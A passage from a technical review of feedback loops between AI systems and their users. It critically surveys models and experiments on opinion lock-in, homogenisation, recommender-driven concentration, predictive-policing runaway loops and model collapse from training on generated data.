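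Researchers would need both trust values to test whether real users are above the threshold. The agent simulation and chat log analysis in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* estimate neither. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated with an LLM barely changed their stated opinions, which suggests that λ₂ is small within one conversation. The value of λ₁ depends on how developers train on user data, which outsiders can rarely observe.

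### Conformity around a distorted average

In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model people who average their neighbours' beliefs and the AI's output, and an AI that averages its previous output and people's beliefs. The weights in each average add up to one, which rules out runaway confidence. Everyone ends up agreeing because, in this model, everyone eventually influences everyone else. The open question is how close the consensus comes to the plain average of everyone's initial evidence.

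In a model with two groups, one twice as large as the other, people listen mostly to members of their own group. Without AI, the larger group's weight in the consensus rises from 67 per cent, its share of the population, towards 80 per cent as the groups become more segregated. If the larger group supplies more than 80 per cent of the AI's training weight, the AI always makes the consensus less accurate. Giving the smaller group extra weight can help, but if people rely only a little on the AI, this works only when segregation is moderate.

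Acemoglu and colleagues proved that when an AI follows current beliefs too quickly, almost no training weights improve the consensus across a whole range of segregation and AI use. Such weights can exist when the AI updates more slowly. Using a separate AI for each topic, trained on the people who know that topic, gave better results on every topic than using no AI.

### The homogenisation spiral

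People can also produce more similar work without changing their minds. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023), every user has a fixed preference about how to do a task, such as the political slant of a news article. The AI starts with an accurate picture of how preferences vary in the population. Users can describe what they want in more or less detail, but detail takes effort. The AI's output is a compromise between the description and the average preference. For a bell curve of preferences, the description gets the weight

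variance of the AI's prior / (variance of the AI's prior + variance of the noise in the description)

where the prior is the range of preferences the AI expects. Each user chooses the level of detail that minimises the squared mismatch plus the cost of the effort, or does the task alone at a fixed cost.

Users with common tastes accept the default output. Those with more unusual tastes explain what they want, and those with the most unusual tastes may work without the AI. The mismatch is largest for people in between, whose tastes are just close enough to the average that they put up with the default.

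The outputs therefore vary less than the preferences, and the next AI learns from the outputs. Suppose its prior variance falls from 1 to 0.25. The weight it gives to a description with a noise variance of 1 then falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The same effort by a user now has less effect on the output, so more users accept the default, and the following generation learns from even narrower data. The AI in this model makes no training errors, so this narrowing can happen without any of the three sources of error behind model collapse.

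When everyone uses the AI, the outcome of the spiral depends on the users with the most unusual preferences. Castro and colleagues proved that if all preferences lie within a limited range, the outputs collapse to a single point after a finite number of rounds. This happens because even the most unusual user can gain only so much from being understood, while the effort required keeps rising. If preferences have no limit but a finite variance, some users always find it worthwhile to explain what they want, so the outputs never collapse completely in finite time. The variance may still shrink towards zero. Castro and colleagues believe this happens when preferences follow a bell curve, but they have no proof, and simulations cannot settle the question because they have to cut off the tails. If extreme preferences are common enough for the variance to be infinite, it stays infinite.

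The option of working alone prevents the collapse. As the AI becomes blander, people with unusual tastes stop using it, and the work they produce on their own enters the training data. The next AI then serves them better, so they return, and the AI starts to become blander again. In the simulations, diversity rose and fell in cycles, and Castro and colleagues proved that it never falls below a positive floor.

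Unusual people are also the most valuable source of fresh data. In a simulated population with a variance of 1, adding data in each round from the most extreme 1 per cent of users kept the variance of outputs at 0.57, while adding data from the 50 per cent nearest the average kept it at only 0.05. In this simulation, the source of the added data mattered far more than the amount, which is what the previous section's theorems on real and synthetic data mostly concern.

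The spiral can lead to several styles instead of one. In simulations, many outputs matched the default exactly while others gathered around a few alternatives on either side, because the AI pulls a user's request towards the nearest cluster it has learned.

The theorems don't predict how many generations a collapse would take. The behaviour they assume is easier to check. Usage records could show whether people with unusual tastes write longer prompts, and whether they are the first to stop using a chatbot when a new version becomes blander.

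### Interests that run to extremes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model how a single user's interest in an item, represented by a number x, changes as the item is shown repeatedly. In their simulation, the user clicks on the item with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A click changes the interest by a small step, and seeing the item without clicking changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. If a click raises interest by 0.01 and x is 1, the chance of a click is 73 per cent, so the average change per showing is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.0046. At x = −1 it is −0.0046. In both cases, showing the item moves the user's interest further from zero on average.

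An interest is "strongly degenerate" if it moves away from its starting point without limit and never comes back. Jiang and colleagues proved that interest in an item is certain to do this if the system keeps showing the item, the steps are bounded, and, far enough out in either direction, the average step points outwards by at least some fixed amount.

An interest is "weakly degenerate" if it passes every level at some time, even if it returns in between. This condition is easy to meet. Suppose each click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a song, and each showing without a click restores it. The interest keeps returning to the middle, but given unlimited time, chance will produce a run of clicks, or of showings without clicks, long enough to carry it past any level. About half the items in the paper's simulation behave this way, so the paper's claim that interest in every item goes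 to infinity is wrong.

In this theory, the recommender controls only how fast a user's interests drift. Jiang and colleagues compared five systems that each showed five items at a time from a catalogue of 100. Interests drifted fastest under a system with information about which items were most self-reinforcing, and slowest under random selection. Under every system except random selection, the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. With a fixed catalogue, any system must keep showing at least one item indefinitely. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend continued random exploration and a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time.

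Whether real interests behave like this depends largely on the sign of k in a simpler version of the model, where each showing of an item changes the user's interest x by kx + b. If k is positive, interest moves exponentially away from −b/k unless it starts exactly there. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. Researchers could estimate k by randomly varying how often people see an item, but they would need a measure of interest other than clicks on the feed. Even a positive k would not establish polarisation or conformity, because the model has only one user. Two users whose interests grow this way might become obsessed with the same five items or with five different items each.

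### People, data and models in one system

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, tried to combine a decline in human thinking with the degradation of models. They use three variables: human cognitive capacity H, data quality Q and model capability M. A fourth quantity, u, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much thinking people hand over to AI. With the linear relations used in the simulation, the rates of change are

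dH/dt = a(1 − u) − buH + r₁

dQ/dt = cH − dαuM + r₂

dM/dt = eQ − fβαuM + r₃

The letters a to f, α and β are positive constants, and the r terms stand for outside help such as education, data curation and better model designs. People gain capacity by thinking for themselves and lose it by relying on AI. Capable people improve the data, AI-generated text degrades it, and the quality of the data affects the next models.

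Wu and colleagues describe three outcomes: all three variables grow together, they settle at a fragile balance, or people and data decline while the model stagnates. They claim that when u reaches a critical value, the healthy equilibrium becomes unstable and the system moves to a degenerate one.

The equations do not support this claim. The first equation contains neither Q nor M, so the quality of the AI never affects people and the feedback loop is not closed. For any fixed u above zero, H settles at (a(1 − u) + r₁)/(bu). If a equals b and there is no outside help (r₁ = 0), this is 3 when u is 0.25, 1 when u is 0.5 and 0.33 when u is 0.75. Q and M also settle, and the equilibrium is stable for every u above zero. As u rises, the equilibrium level falls smoothly, with no switch from one equilibrium to another. The paper places its threshold where the slope of the data-quality curve changes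 most, which is only a bend in the curve. To close the loop, u would have to depend on M, for example because people rely more on better models.

Wu and colleagues assume in their first equation that reliance on AI weakens human thinking, so their model cannot provide evidence that it does. They call the system minimal and conceptual, and list four predictions. The first three are that people who depend more on AI will write less varied text, rare patterns will disappear from the data, and models will do worse on unfamiliar material. Researchers can measure all three, but the homogenisation spiral and ordinary model collapse also predict some of these losses, so finding them would not favour this model over the others. The fourth prediction, a sudden change beyond some level of reliance, would be more distinctive. But the equations produce only a gradual decline, so a sudden one would be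 evidence against the model as it stands.

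## Simulations of users and systems that adapt to each other

In a simulation of the feedback loop, a program imitates people's choices, researchers train a recommender algorithm on those choices, and the algorithm's suggestions influence the program's next choices. If an effect appears, the program's assumptions are enough to produce it, but real people may not fit those assumptions, and the effect may be weaker among them. Pedreschi and colleagues value simulations because other researchers can repeat them and vary one factor at a time, but warn that fixing the parameters in advance can rule out effects nobody expected.

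### Simulated shoppers and listeners

The February 2026 simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues started from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of Last.fm, a service that logs what people listen to. The researchers used the first six months of each dataset to train and test the recommender, then simulated the next 24 months. Each day, every simulated user made as many choices as the real person had made, but the program determined what they chose.

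The adoption rate is the probability that a choice comes from the recommender's list of 20 items. Barlacchi and colleagues set it to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent. They retrained the recommender after every simulated month, so that it learned from choices it had influenced. They compared eight algorithms. The simplest, ItemKNN, recommends items that often occur with a user's earlier choices, and several others are neural networks.

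When simulated users ignore the list, they choose from a set of candidates. The most popular items overall make up 40 per cent of this set, the user's own most frequent past choices another 40 per cent, and random unfamiliar items the rest. Leaving aside a bonus for rare items and some random noise, the appeal of a candidate depends on

G × ln(1 + s)

where s is the item's popularity and G is the Gini coefficient of the user's own past choices. The probability of choosing an item rises exponentially with its appeal. How steeply it rises depends on a temperature, which the researchers set for each user from how quickly that person tried new items in the real data. At a temperature of 1, an item with a popularity of 1,000 is about 2.5 times as likely a choice as one with a popularity of 10 if G is 0.2, and 15 times as likely if G is 0.6. Users with uneven habits therefore lean towards popular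 items even if they never see a recommendation.

### Concentration and similarity

On Amazon, the strongest effect came from SpectralCF, an algorithm that looks for large-scale patterns in the network of buyers and items. At the end of the simulation, the collective Gini coefficient, calculated over all items, was 0.71 with no adoption and 0.95 with full adoption. In one comparison, coffee, a popular item, had 36 per cent more purchases at 80 per cent adoption than at 20 per cent, while electrical outlets, a less popular item, had 86 per cent fewer. The "items" appear to be product categories, so the simulation is about people buying the same kinds of things, not the same brands.

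Barlacchi and colleagues measured the similarity of two users as the number of items both had bought, divided by the number that either had bought. Average similarity on Amazon more than doubled between no adoption and full adoption under SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2. It rose fastest as adoption approached 100 per cent, a level that real shoppers are unlikely to reach.

On Last.fm, similarity rose by at most about 15 per cent, and under ItemKNN it fell slightly. The overall direction is unclear, because the paper's monthly curves, averaged over all algorithms, show slightly lower similarity at higher adoption rates. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the larger catalogue, which has 9,254 artists against 1,448 items on Amazon, so listeners overlap less. Plays also became more concentrated on the most popular music, but the extra plays came from people who already listened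 to it, and it gained almost no new listeners.

Some of the effect on Amazon may not depend on a feedback loop. In tests before the simulation began, SpectralCF's recommendations covered only 1.7 per cent of the items, or about 25. DCN-V2 covered 4 per cent and BPR 7 per cent, while every other algorithm covered at least 39 per cent. The three algorithms that made shoppers most alike were the ones that recommended the fewest items from the start. If purchases were spread evenly over just 25 of the 1,448 items, the Gini coefficient would already be 0.98. The researchers report no run in which the recommender never changes, which would be needed to measure what retraining added.

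### Does individual diversity fall over time?

In October 2025, Barlacchi and colleagues reported the diversity paradox in an earlier simulation with the Amazon data. Individual choices became more varied, while collective choices became less varied. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for most of the increase in individual diversity.

In their 2026 paper, the researchers conclude instead that the paradox arises largely from comparing adoption rates at a single point in time, and that the apparent gain for individuals is illusory. At the end of the simulation, individual consumption was still more even at higher adoption rates. The effect was sharp on Last.fm and mild on Amazon, where some algorithms slightly reduced individual diversity at medium adoption rates. But when the researchers held the adoption rate fixed and followed users from month to month, individual diversity fell under every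 algorithm.

Barlacchi and colleagues say that the fall occurred at all the adoption rates they tested, which included zero. With zero adoption, nobody follows a recommendation, so the recommender cannot have caused the fall there. They give no separate figures for this case but describe the trend as similar at every rate. The simulated users' habits could explain part of the fall, since so many of their candidates are past favourites.

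The way the researchers measure diversity could explain another part. They calculate each user's Gini coefficient from everything that person has bought so far. Suppose half of someone's purchases are coffee, and the other half are things they buy only once:

| Purchases so far | Times they bought coffee | Other items, bought once each | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.41 |
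| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.49 |

This person's habits never change, and they keep trying new things, but their measured diversity falls.

Similarity can also rise just because histories get longer. If two people pick items at random from a catalogue of 100, their similarity is about 5 per cent once each has picked ten different items and about 33 per cent once each has picked fifty. On Amazon, similarity rose over time at every adoption rate.

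Comparing different adoption rates in the same month avoids this problem, because each user makes the same number of choices whatever the rate. It also isolates the recommender's effect. The paradox still appears in this comparison, at least on Amazon, where most algorithms made individual consumption somewhat more even and collective consumption less even.

Consumption can become more even without becoming more varied. A person who buys two things equally often has a Gini coefficient of 0, and so does a person who buys a hundred things equally often. Barlacchi and colleagues warn that under SpectralCF, Last.fm users only divided their attention differently among music they already knew, rather than really exploring more.

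### Restaurants and bars in New York

Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026), in *The urban impact of AI*, applied the same approach to apps that suggest places to go. They used the Foursquare visits logged by 1,083 people in New York. They trained the recommender on 210 days of data, then simulated the remaining 94 days, retraining it every week. The simulation keeps the time of each real visit and the type of place, such as a restaurant, but chooses a new venue.

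People who follow the recommender pick from its top suggestions of the right type within a certain distance. The others either return to a place they know or explore. The probability of exploring is

0.6 × S^(−0.21)

where S is the number of places they have already visited. It is 37 per cent after ten places and 23 per cent after a hundred. Earlier researchers estimated these numbers from real movements, so this part of the user model has a firmer basis than the simulated shopper's fixed 40–40–20 mix.

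All the algorithms spread individuals' visits more evenly across venues. The largest change came from MultiVAE, a neural network that learns a compressed description of each person's history. Under full adoption, it lowered the average individual Gini coefficient from about 0.2 to 0.09, but the collective coefficient rose from about 0.48 to 0.70. Both changes could happen together because people's new destinations were often the same. The most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33 per cent of links between people and venues in the training data, but 57 per cent of the links from first-time visits in the simulation. Among the 15 people who most often crossed paths with others, the share of pairs who visited the same venue in the same period rose from 11 to 90 per cent.

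The collective effect varied more between algorithms than the paper's summary suggests. Four of the seven algorithms concentrated visits. ItemKNN spread them slightly, as did LightGCN and BPRMF except under full adoption. BPRMF is a version of BPR, which sharply concentrated purchases in the Amazon simulation. One likely reason is that the New York recommender can suggest only venues of the right type within reach, so it cannot send everyone to the same few places. An algorithm's effect in one setting therefore does not reliably predict its effect in another.

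The results also depend on how a simulation models its users. When Mauro and colleagues' simulated people explore on their own, they prefer areas with many venues, but they don't know which venues are popular and can't learn this from friends. Without recommendations, their visits are therefore probably more spread out than in a real city, which makes the recommender's effect look larger. The simulated Amazon shoppers, by contrast, consider bestsellers even without a recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which changing the model of user choice significantly changed the predicted diversity.

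Mauro and colleagues also retrained MultiVAE daily instead of weekly and found no substantial difference. As with SpectralCF, much of the effect may already have been present in the first trained model, but only a run without retraining could show whether it was. The researchers describe their work as a "what-if" analysis and offer its results as conjectures to test on real platforms. Simulations with Tokyo data gave similar results, but they used the same user model and so do not test its assumptions.

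### Patrols that find crime where they look

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, ran the same model with the feedback and with a correction that removes it. The shopping and city simulations lack this comparison, though predictive policing is not a case of polarisation, model collapse or conformity.

In the simplest model, one officer covers two districts. Each day, the program sends the officer to a district chosen at random, with probability proportional to the number of incidents on file from that district. If the officer discovers a crime there, the program adds it to the file. Suppose both districts have the same crime rate and the file starts with one incident from each. The first district's long-run share of patrols is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Patrols don't settle at an even split, despite the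 equal crime rates, because early chance discoveries determine where the program sends the officer later.

Ensign and colleagues prove that if the crime rates in two districts are 10 and 11 per cent, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. The shift is very slow because the logarithm of the first district's count of recorded incidents grows 10/11 as fast as the logarithm of the second's. For the second district to go from half of the patrols to nine tenths, its count must therefore grow by a factor of about 9¹¹, or 31 billion. With ten recorded incidents from each district at the start and one patrol a day, this would typically take billions of years.

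The loop works much faster when the crime rates differ more and the system deletes old data. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, the two districts had 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. Each recorded incident had a 1 per cent chance of being deleted every day, which kept the record small and gave each new incident more weight. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first district alone.

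The correction discards some of the incidents that officers discover. If they patrol district A on 90 per cent of days and district B on 10 per cent, the program throws away 90 per cent of the discoveries from A and 10 per cent of those from B. The rates at which new incidents enter the file are then

A: 0.9 × 0.1 × A's crime rate

B: 0.1 × 0.9 × B's crime rate

The patrol shares cancel out, so the file grows in proportion to the true crime rates. With this correction, the simulated patrols settled around the right shares. The two versions differ only in the correction, so the feedback must have caused the runaway.

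Crime reports from residents also limit the feedback loop, because they do not depend on where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot remove the distortion entirely. But if reported and discovered crimes are given equal weight in their formula, the first Oakland district gets about 60 per cent of patrols instead of the correct 56.7. These independent data reduce a complete runaway to an error of about three percentage points, much as fresh real data limit model collapse.

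Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the correction, the patrol shares varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the right level. Adding it made them fluctuate around the correct share, though still with a lot of noise. These results all assume that both discoveries and residents' reports follow the true crime rate. The researchers say there is considerable evidence that real crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, which might make the correction fail.

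### Language models as simulated people

Researchers can simulate people by having an LLM play them, instead of writing equations for how they react. To illustrate their lock-in theorem, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people with opinions on a topic from the Reddit forum "Change My View", such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The model also played an authority, which saw the group's opinions and drew on them in its answers. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and then restated their opinions in fewer than ten words.

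Another model rated the opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the opinions ended up near 0.1 or 0.9, and eight runs with different topics and starting opinions gave similar results. In the example Qiu and colleagues show in detail, the opinions started in two camps and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. The group had moved towards one end of the scale, but its members had become more alike, which is conformity rather than polarisation.

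The instructions may explain much of this. The prompts described the authority as having expertise and specified how much the agents trusted it, such as "moderately high". Agents were also forbidden to call the issue complex and had to take an "unambiguous stance", so they were likely to leave the middle of the scale whether or not the authority learned from them. Real people may be much harder to move, as the debates in *Beyond One-Way Influence* suggest.

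Another LLM had selected the ends of the scale from the initial statements, and these were not always extreme opinions either. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier, one end was the fairly ordinary view that staying was a personal choice that does not diminish her legacy.

Qiu and colleagues report no comparison with an authority that ignored the agents, although a fixed authority that everyone trusts could also bring about agreement. Chance could too, because the authority in the published transcripts receives only five of the group's opinions at a time and must choose one. Repeated copying from small samples can eliminate opinions, just as it eliminates words in a model trained on its own output. The agents also received no new evidence about the topic, which Qiu and colleagues want to add in future simulations.

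In an earlier version of Qiu and colleagues' simulation, 100 simulated users learned from an LLM tutor and edited a shared list of statements, which the tutor also read. The list could hold only 100 statements, so the program dropped those that users had ranked lowest. In two of three runs, a single topic took over the whole list. One run ended up with only research integrity, and the other with only the thalamus, a part of the brain. When Qiu and colleagues removed the limit, the lock-in disappeared. They concluded that the limit had been its main cause and abandoned the design.

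## Training experiments on model collapse

In experiments on model collapse, researchers repeatedly retrain real networks on generated text or images. The output goes straight into the next training set, so these experiments test only one link of the loop, from data to the next system. Unlike the Gaussian example, they involve all three sources of error.

### The first experiments on text and faces

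Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. They then trained the next model on these continuations, which made up a dataset as large as the original. Their published examples run to the ninth generation.

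The researchers measured the damage by the models' perplexity on real articles. A model with a perplexity of 34 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones. Fine-tuning on real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When the researchers kept no real data, later models lost performance, which the paper describes ambiguously as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62, since a rise from 20 to 28 would not fit the starting value of 34. Those models would still have kept about two thirds or more of the improvement from fine-tuning.

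In another run, the training data for every generation included a random 10 per cent of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. But these models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

The text itself deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues suspected repetition might be the cause and penalised it, but perplexity then doubled compared with the original run.

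They probably made the collapse worse by generating text with beam search rather than drawing at random from the model's predictions. Beam search follows several promising continuations at once and ends with a very probable one. Such methods over-represent common text even if the model has learned its data perfectly, according to *FORTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025).

Alemohammad and colleagues ran similar loops with image models. Depending on the loop, they replaced the real images with generated ones, added generated images to a fixed set of real ones, or supplied new real images in every round. They concluded that a fixed set of real images only delays the decline in quality or variety. But according to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, they discarded earlier generated images in almost all of these experiments. The exception was half of one experiment, which used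 the face generator whose error levelled off.

### Keeping the earlier data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the replace and accumulate regimes. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories containing 470 million tokens. Each model then generated a new set of stories of the same size, which either replaced the existing data or was added to it. The table gives the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity) on test stories.

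| Model | First generation | Fourth, replace | Fourth, accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

For the smallest model, replacing the data raised perplexity from about 6 to 11 in the fourth generation and 18 in the tenth. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 had an even larger effect, with the loss reaching 9.85 by the tenth generation, a perplexity of about 19,000.

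The loss fell when data accumulated, but by the fourth generation those models were also training on four times as much text. In a smaller test, adding generated stories helped less than repeating the real ones. One pass over a fifth of the original stories gave a loss of 2.56. Adding three generated sets of the same size lowered it to 2.28, while training on the real stories three times lowered it to 1.99.

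The quantity of data explains only part of the benefit of accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues discarded all earlier data but had the smallest model generate as many stories as the accumulated set contained. The fourth-generation loss was 2.18, which means the extra stories prevented a little over a third of the damage from replacement.

The contrast between replacement and accumulation also appeared in other kinds of model. In a model of molecular shapes, most of the degradation under replacement occurred in the first generation trained on synthetic data, while accumulation kept the loss roughly constant over eight rounds. In a face generator, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories used in the language experiments, so those experiments kept a fixed starting dataset but did not show how well models preserve human writing.

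### From new images to copies

Shi and colleagues found another sign of collapse in image-generating diffusion models. Early models produced new pictures, but after several rounds of replacement the models could only copy their training images, which earlier models had generated. The researchers tracked this change by measuring, at each round, the average distance between a generated image and the most similar image in the training set. Their model had about 16 million parameters and learned from 32,768 tiny photographs.

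The distance fell almost exponentially from round to round, and more slowly when the training set was larger. With only 1,024 images, the model copied its training images from the beginning. Shi and colleagues attribute the change to the tight clusters that form in the generated data. A training set with many near-duplicates holds less information, so the next model can memorise it more easily. The logarithm of the distance correlated strongly (0.91) with the training set's entropy, a measure of how widely its images are scattered, and much more weakly with the training set's variance.

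### Adding fresh data in each round

Khelifa and colleagues trained diffusion models on small pictures of clothing, with fresh real images making up 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the training data in each round. The generated pictures quickly lost sharpness and variety at 10 per cent but stayed close to the originals at 90 per cent.

The paper also maps how long old errors persist. At 10 per cent fresh data, errors from the first generation still affected the tenth. At 50 per cent, errors faded within three or four generations, and at 90 per cent only the latest errors mattered. But Khelifa and colleagues appear to have calculated the map for the clothing pictures using the discount factor from their theorem. If so, the map illustrates the theorem but does not test it. The samples support the broader conclusion that more fresh data means less decline, but they do not show how much fresh data a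 developer would need.

### Filtering and checking the output

Developers who cannot get more real data might choose more carefully among the data they have. Shi and colleagues tried a method that starts with one image and repeatedly adds the image farthest from those already chosen. They scored the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images match real ones more closely. In one loop that kept all earlier images but trained on a sample of fixed size, the FID in the eighth round was 75.7 with random sampling and 44.7 with the selection method.

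Much of this gain probably came from recovering real data. In a test with faces, 65 per cent of the images that the method selected in the eighth round were real, compared with 12.5 per cent in a random sample. The method selects real images without using labels that identify them, because they lie outside the clusters of generated ones. It therefore works best when the developer has kept the originals. Shi and colleagues note that it requires a lot of computation.

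Han, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, propose filtering a model's output before training the next model on it. People or a program first label some early examples as good or bad. A small network then learns to select data that pull the next model towards an estimate based on the good examples. Han and colleagues report that this prevents collapse without larger and larger samples. However, they tested it on numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the labels add information from outside the loop. Any error in the estimate would also pass to later models.

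A simpler idea is to watermark generated text and images with a hidden signal, so that developers could find and remove this content before training. Xie and Hu list watermarking among the existing remedies, but Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues note that few developers have adopted it.

### A different training loss

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues changed the loss function rather than the training data. They observed that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to text it wrote than to unseen text. Their method, truncated cross-entropy, ignores every token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9, so training concentrates on the less predictable tokens.

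The researchers tested this on versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters each. They divided a real dataset into six parts and trained on the first. At each later stage, the current model rewrote all the existing training data, and the researchers added one new part of real text. Over the six stages, real text fell from all of the training data to about a sixth of it.

The researchers measured the time to failure by asking questions about the first part of the data, which the models had rewritten at every stage. The model had to prefer a true continuation to a false one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. They defined failure as a score below 75 per cent. Llama failed between the first and second generations with the standard loss, and after three generations with the altered loss. They describe this as 2.3 times as long, although the paper's conclusion says 1.7.

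Results on other tests are less favourable. These are Llama's scores, in per cent, before and after five rounds with Wikipedia text:

| Test | Standard loss, before | Standard loss, after | Altered loss, before | Altered loss, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 75.1 | 63.3 | 76.8 | 63.6 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 58.5 | 45.7 | 61.8 | 48.4 |
| Facts from the training text | 64.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 | 71.4 |

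The model trained with the altered loss had better final scores in all three tests. In grammar and common sense, however, it also started higher and then declined slightly more than the standard model, so the method improved the initial training without slowing the decline. Knowledge of facts rose under both losses, probably because each round also added new real articles. On a second dataset, which included reasoning and maths problems, the altered loss had a clearer advantage in grammar, with a score of 77.6 per cent after five rounds compared with 72.1 per cent for the standard loss.

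The experiment cannot show how much of the decline came from synthetic data. Each stage continued training the previous model, and long fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can itself erase other abilities. A loop with only real text would have measured that effect. *SIGMA* (2026) can separate part of that effect because one version restarts every generation from the same base model, while another continues from the previous generation's parameters.

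### Useful variables that disappear before training

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, study how useful predictors can be lost before researchers fit the final model. Researchers with thousands of possible predictors often begin by discarding those that seem unrelated to the outcome. If an earlier model supplied the outcomes, its errors affect how the predictors are ranked, and researchers may discard a useful one, which no later model can then use.

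Zhang and Chen tested how model collapse affects gene selection, using a riboflavin (vitamin B2) dataset with only 71 samples and the activity of 4,088 genes. They generated new outcomes in each generation with a simple statistical model and selected genes with three common ranking rules. Under all three rules, the selected genes drifted away from those that would have been selected using the real outcomes. Predictions got worse even when the final model was trained on real outcomes, so the choice of genes alone caused some of the decline.

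Their theory explains the drift. In the simplest case, with unrelated predictors and no noise, each generation keeps a share of the remaining signal equal to the number of training examples divided by the number of predictors. With 50 examples and 100 predictors, less than a thousandth of the original signal is left after ten generations. Eventually the selection of predictors is no better than chance, so if it keeps ten out of 100, each useful predictor has a 10 per cent chance of being kept.

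Keeping real outcomes for half of the samples reduced the damage in the gene data, and accumulating all earlier data generally reduced it more. In the simple case above, accumulation preserves half of the signal indefinitely. But when predictors are strongly correlated, a ranking based on the accumulated data may put a useless predictor above a useful one, and a larger sample makes that wrong ranking more certain. So accumulation can fail in a pipeline that selects variables first, even if it keeps the final model's error bounded in the usual theory.

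### Accuracy without variety

A model can keep producing good individual outputs while their range shrinks. Shi and colleagues showed this with handwritten digits, using guidance, a common technique that steers a diffusion model towards a requested category. Guidance made the digits clearer, but after a few rounds the digits within each category were nearly identical. The FID, a measure of image quality and variety where lower is better, was still slightly better with guidance (66.2) than without it (74.4) in the eighth round. Selecting more varied training images lowered the FID to 22.4.

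The face generator trained on accumulating data in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* lost variety in a different way. When it generated faces freely, it rarely included glasses or accessories any more. It could still represent these details, because it could reproduce glasses or a hat when the researchers gave it a photograph of someone wearing them.

Language models also lose variety. According to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), Guo and colleagues found that all three kinds of variety they measured fell from one generation to the next. *SynthSentry* (2026) reports that language models' fluency and factual accuracy can diverge under recursive training, and that models of computer code degrade too.

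The average losses in the TinyStories table are a poor measure of variety. If one token in a thousand is of a rare kind, and a model comes to give these tokens only a thousandth of their former probability, the average loss rises by ln(1,000)/1,000, or about 0.007. Under accumulation, the loss in the table fell by at least 0.08, which could easily hide a rise that small. The language results show that accumulation protected average performance, but not whether it protected rare cases.

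### How realistic the experiments are

The models in these experiments are small, with 9 million to about a billion parameters. Shumailov and colleagues avoided training from scratch because, by their estimate, training one moderately large model would emit twice as much carbon dioxide as an American does in a lifetime. The datasets are also small. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 32,000 times as many as TinyStories contains.

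It is unclear whether larger models would do better or worse. Xie and Hu write that larger models tend to amplify collapse. In the TinyStories experiments, however, replacing the data raised the loss by 0.66 for the 12-million-parameter Llama model but by only about 0.5 for the 126-million-parameter one. This range of model sizes is too narrow to support a forecast for models thousands of times larger.

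Full replacement is the least realistic condition, because large developers keep their old data and filter what they add. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues designed their test to answer this criticism, with a growing dataset and new real text at every stage. But their models rewrote all the older text each time, so all the original human text except the newest part was still replaced. The test also relies on a single model that learns from its own writing, whereas text on the web comes from many models. The altered loss depends on the model being unusually confident about generated text, and it may not be when other models wrote that text.

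The accumulation experiments may understate the risk of collapse because they add generated data slowly. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, each generation adds only as much data as the original set contained, so a sixth of the total is still real after five additions. Image experiments by Martínez and colleagues, which the paper discusses, did show rapid deterioration under accumulation, but apparently only when each round added twice as much generated data as the whole existing collection. At that rate, the real share falls to a third after one round and to 0.4 per cent after five.

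## Laboratory experiments that run the loop with people

Researchers can bring people back into the loop by letting each participant's response change what later participants see. This is expensive because every round needs new people, and one complete run of the loop counts as a single observation, however many people take part.

### A news ranking that responds to its readers

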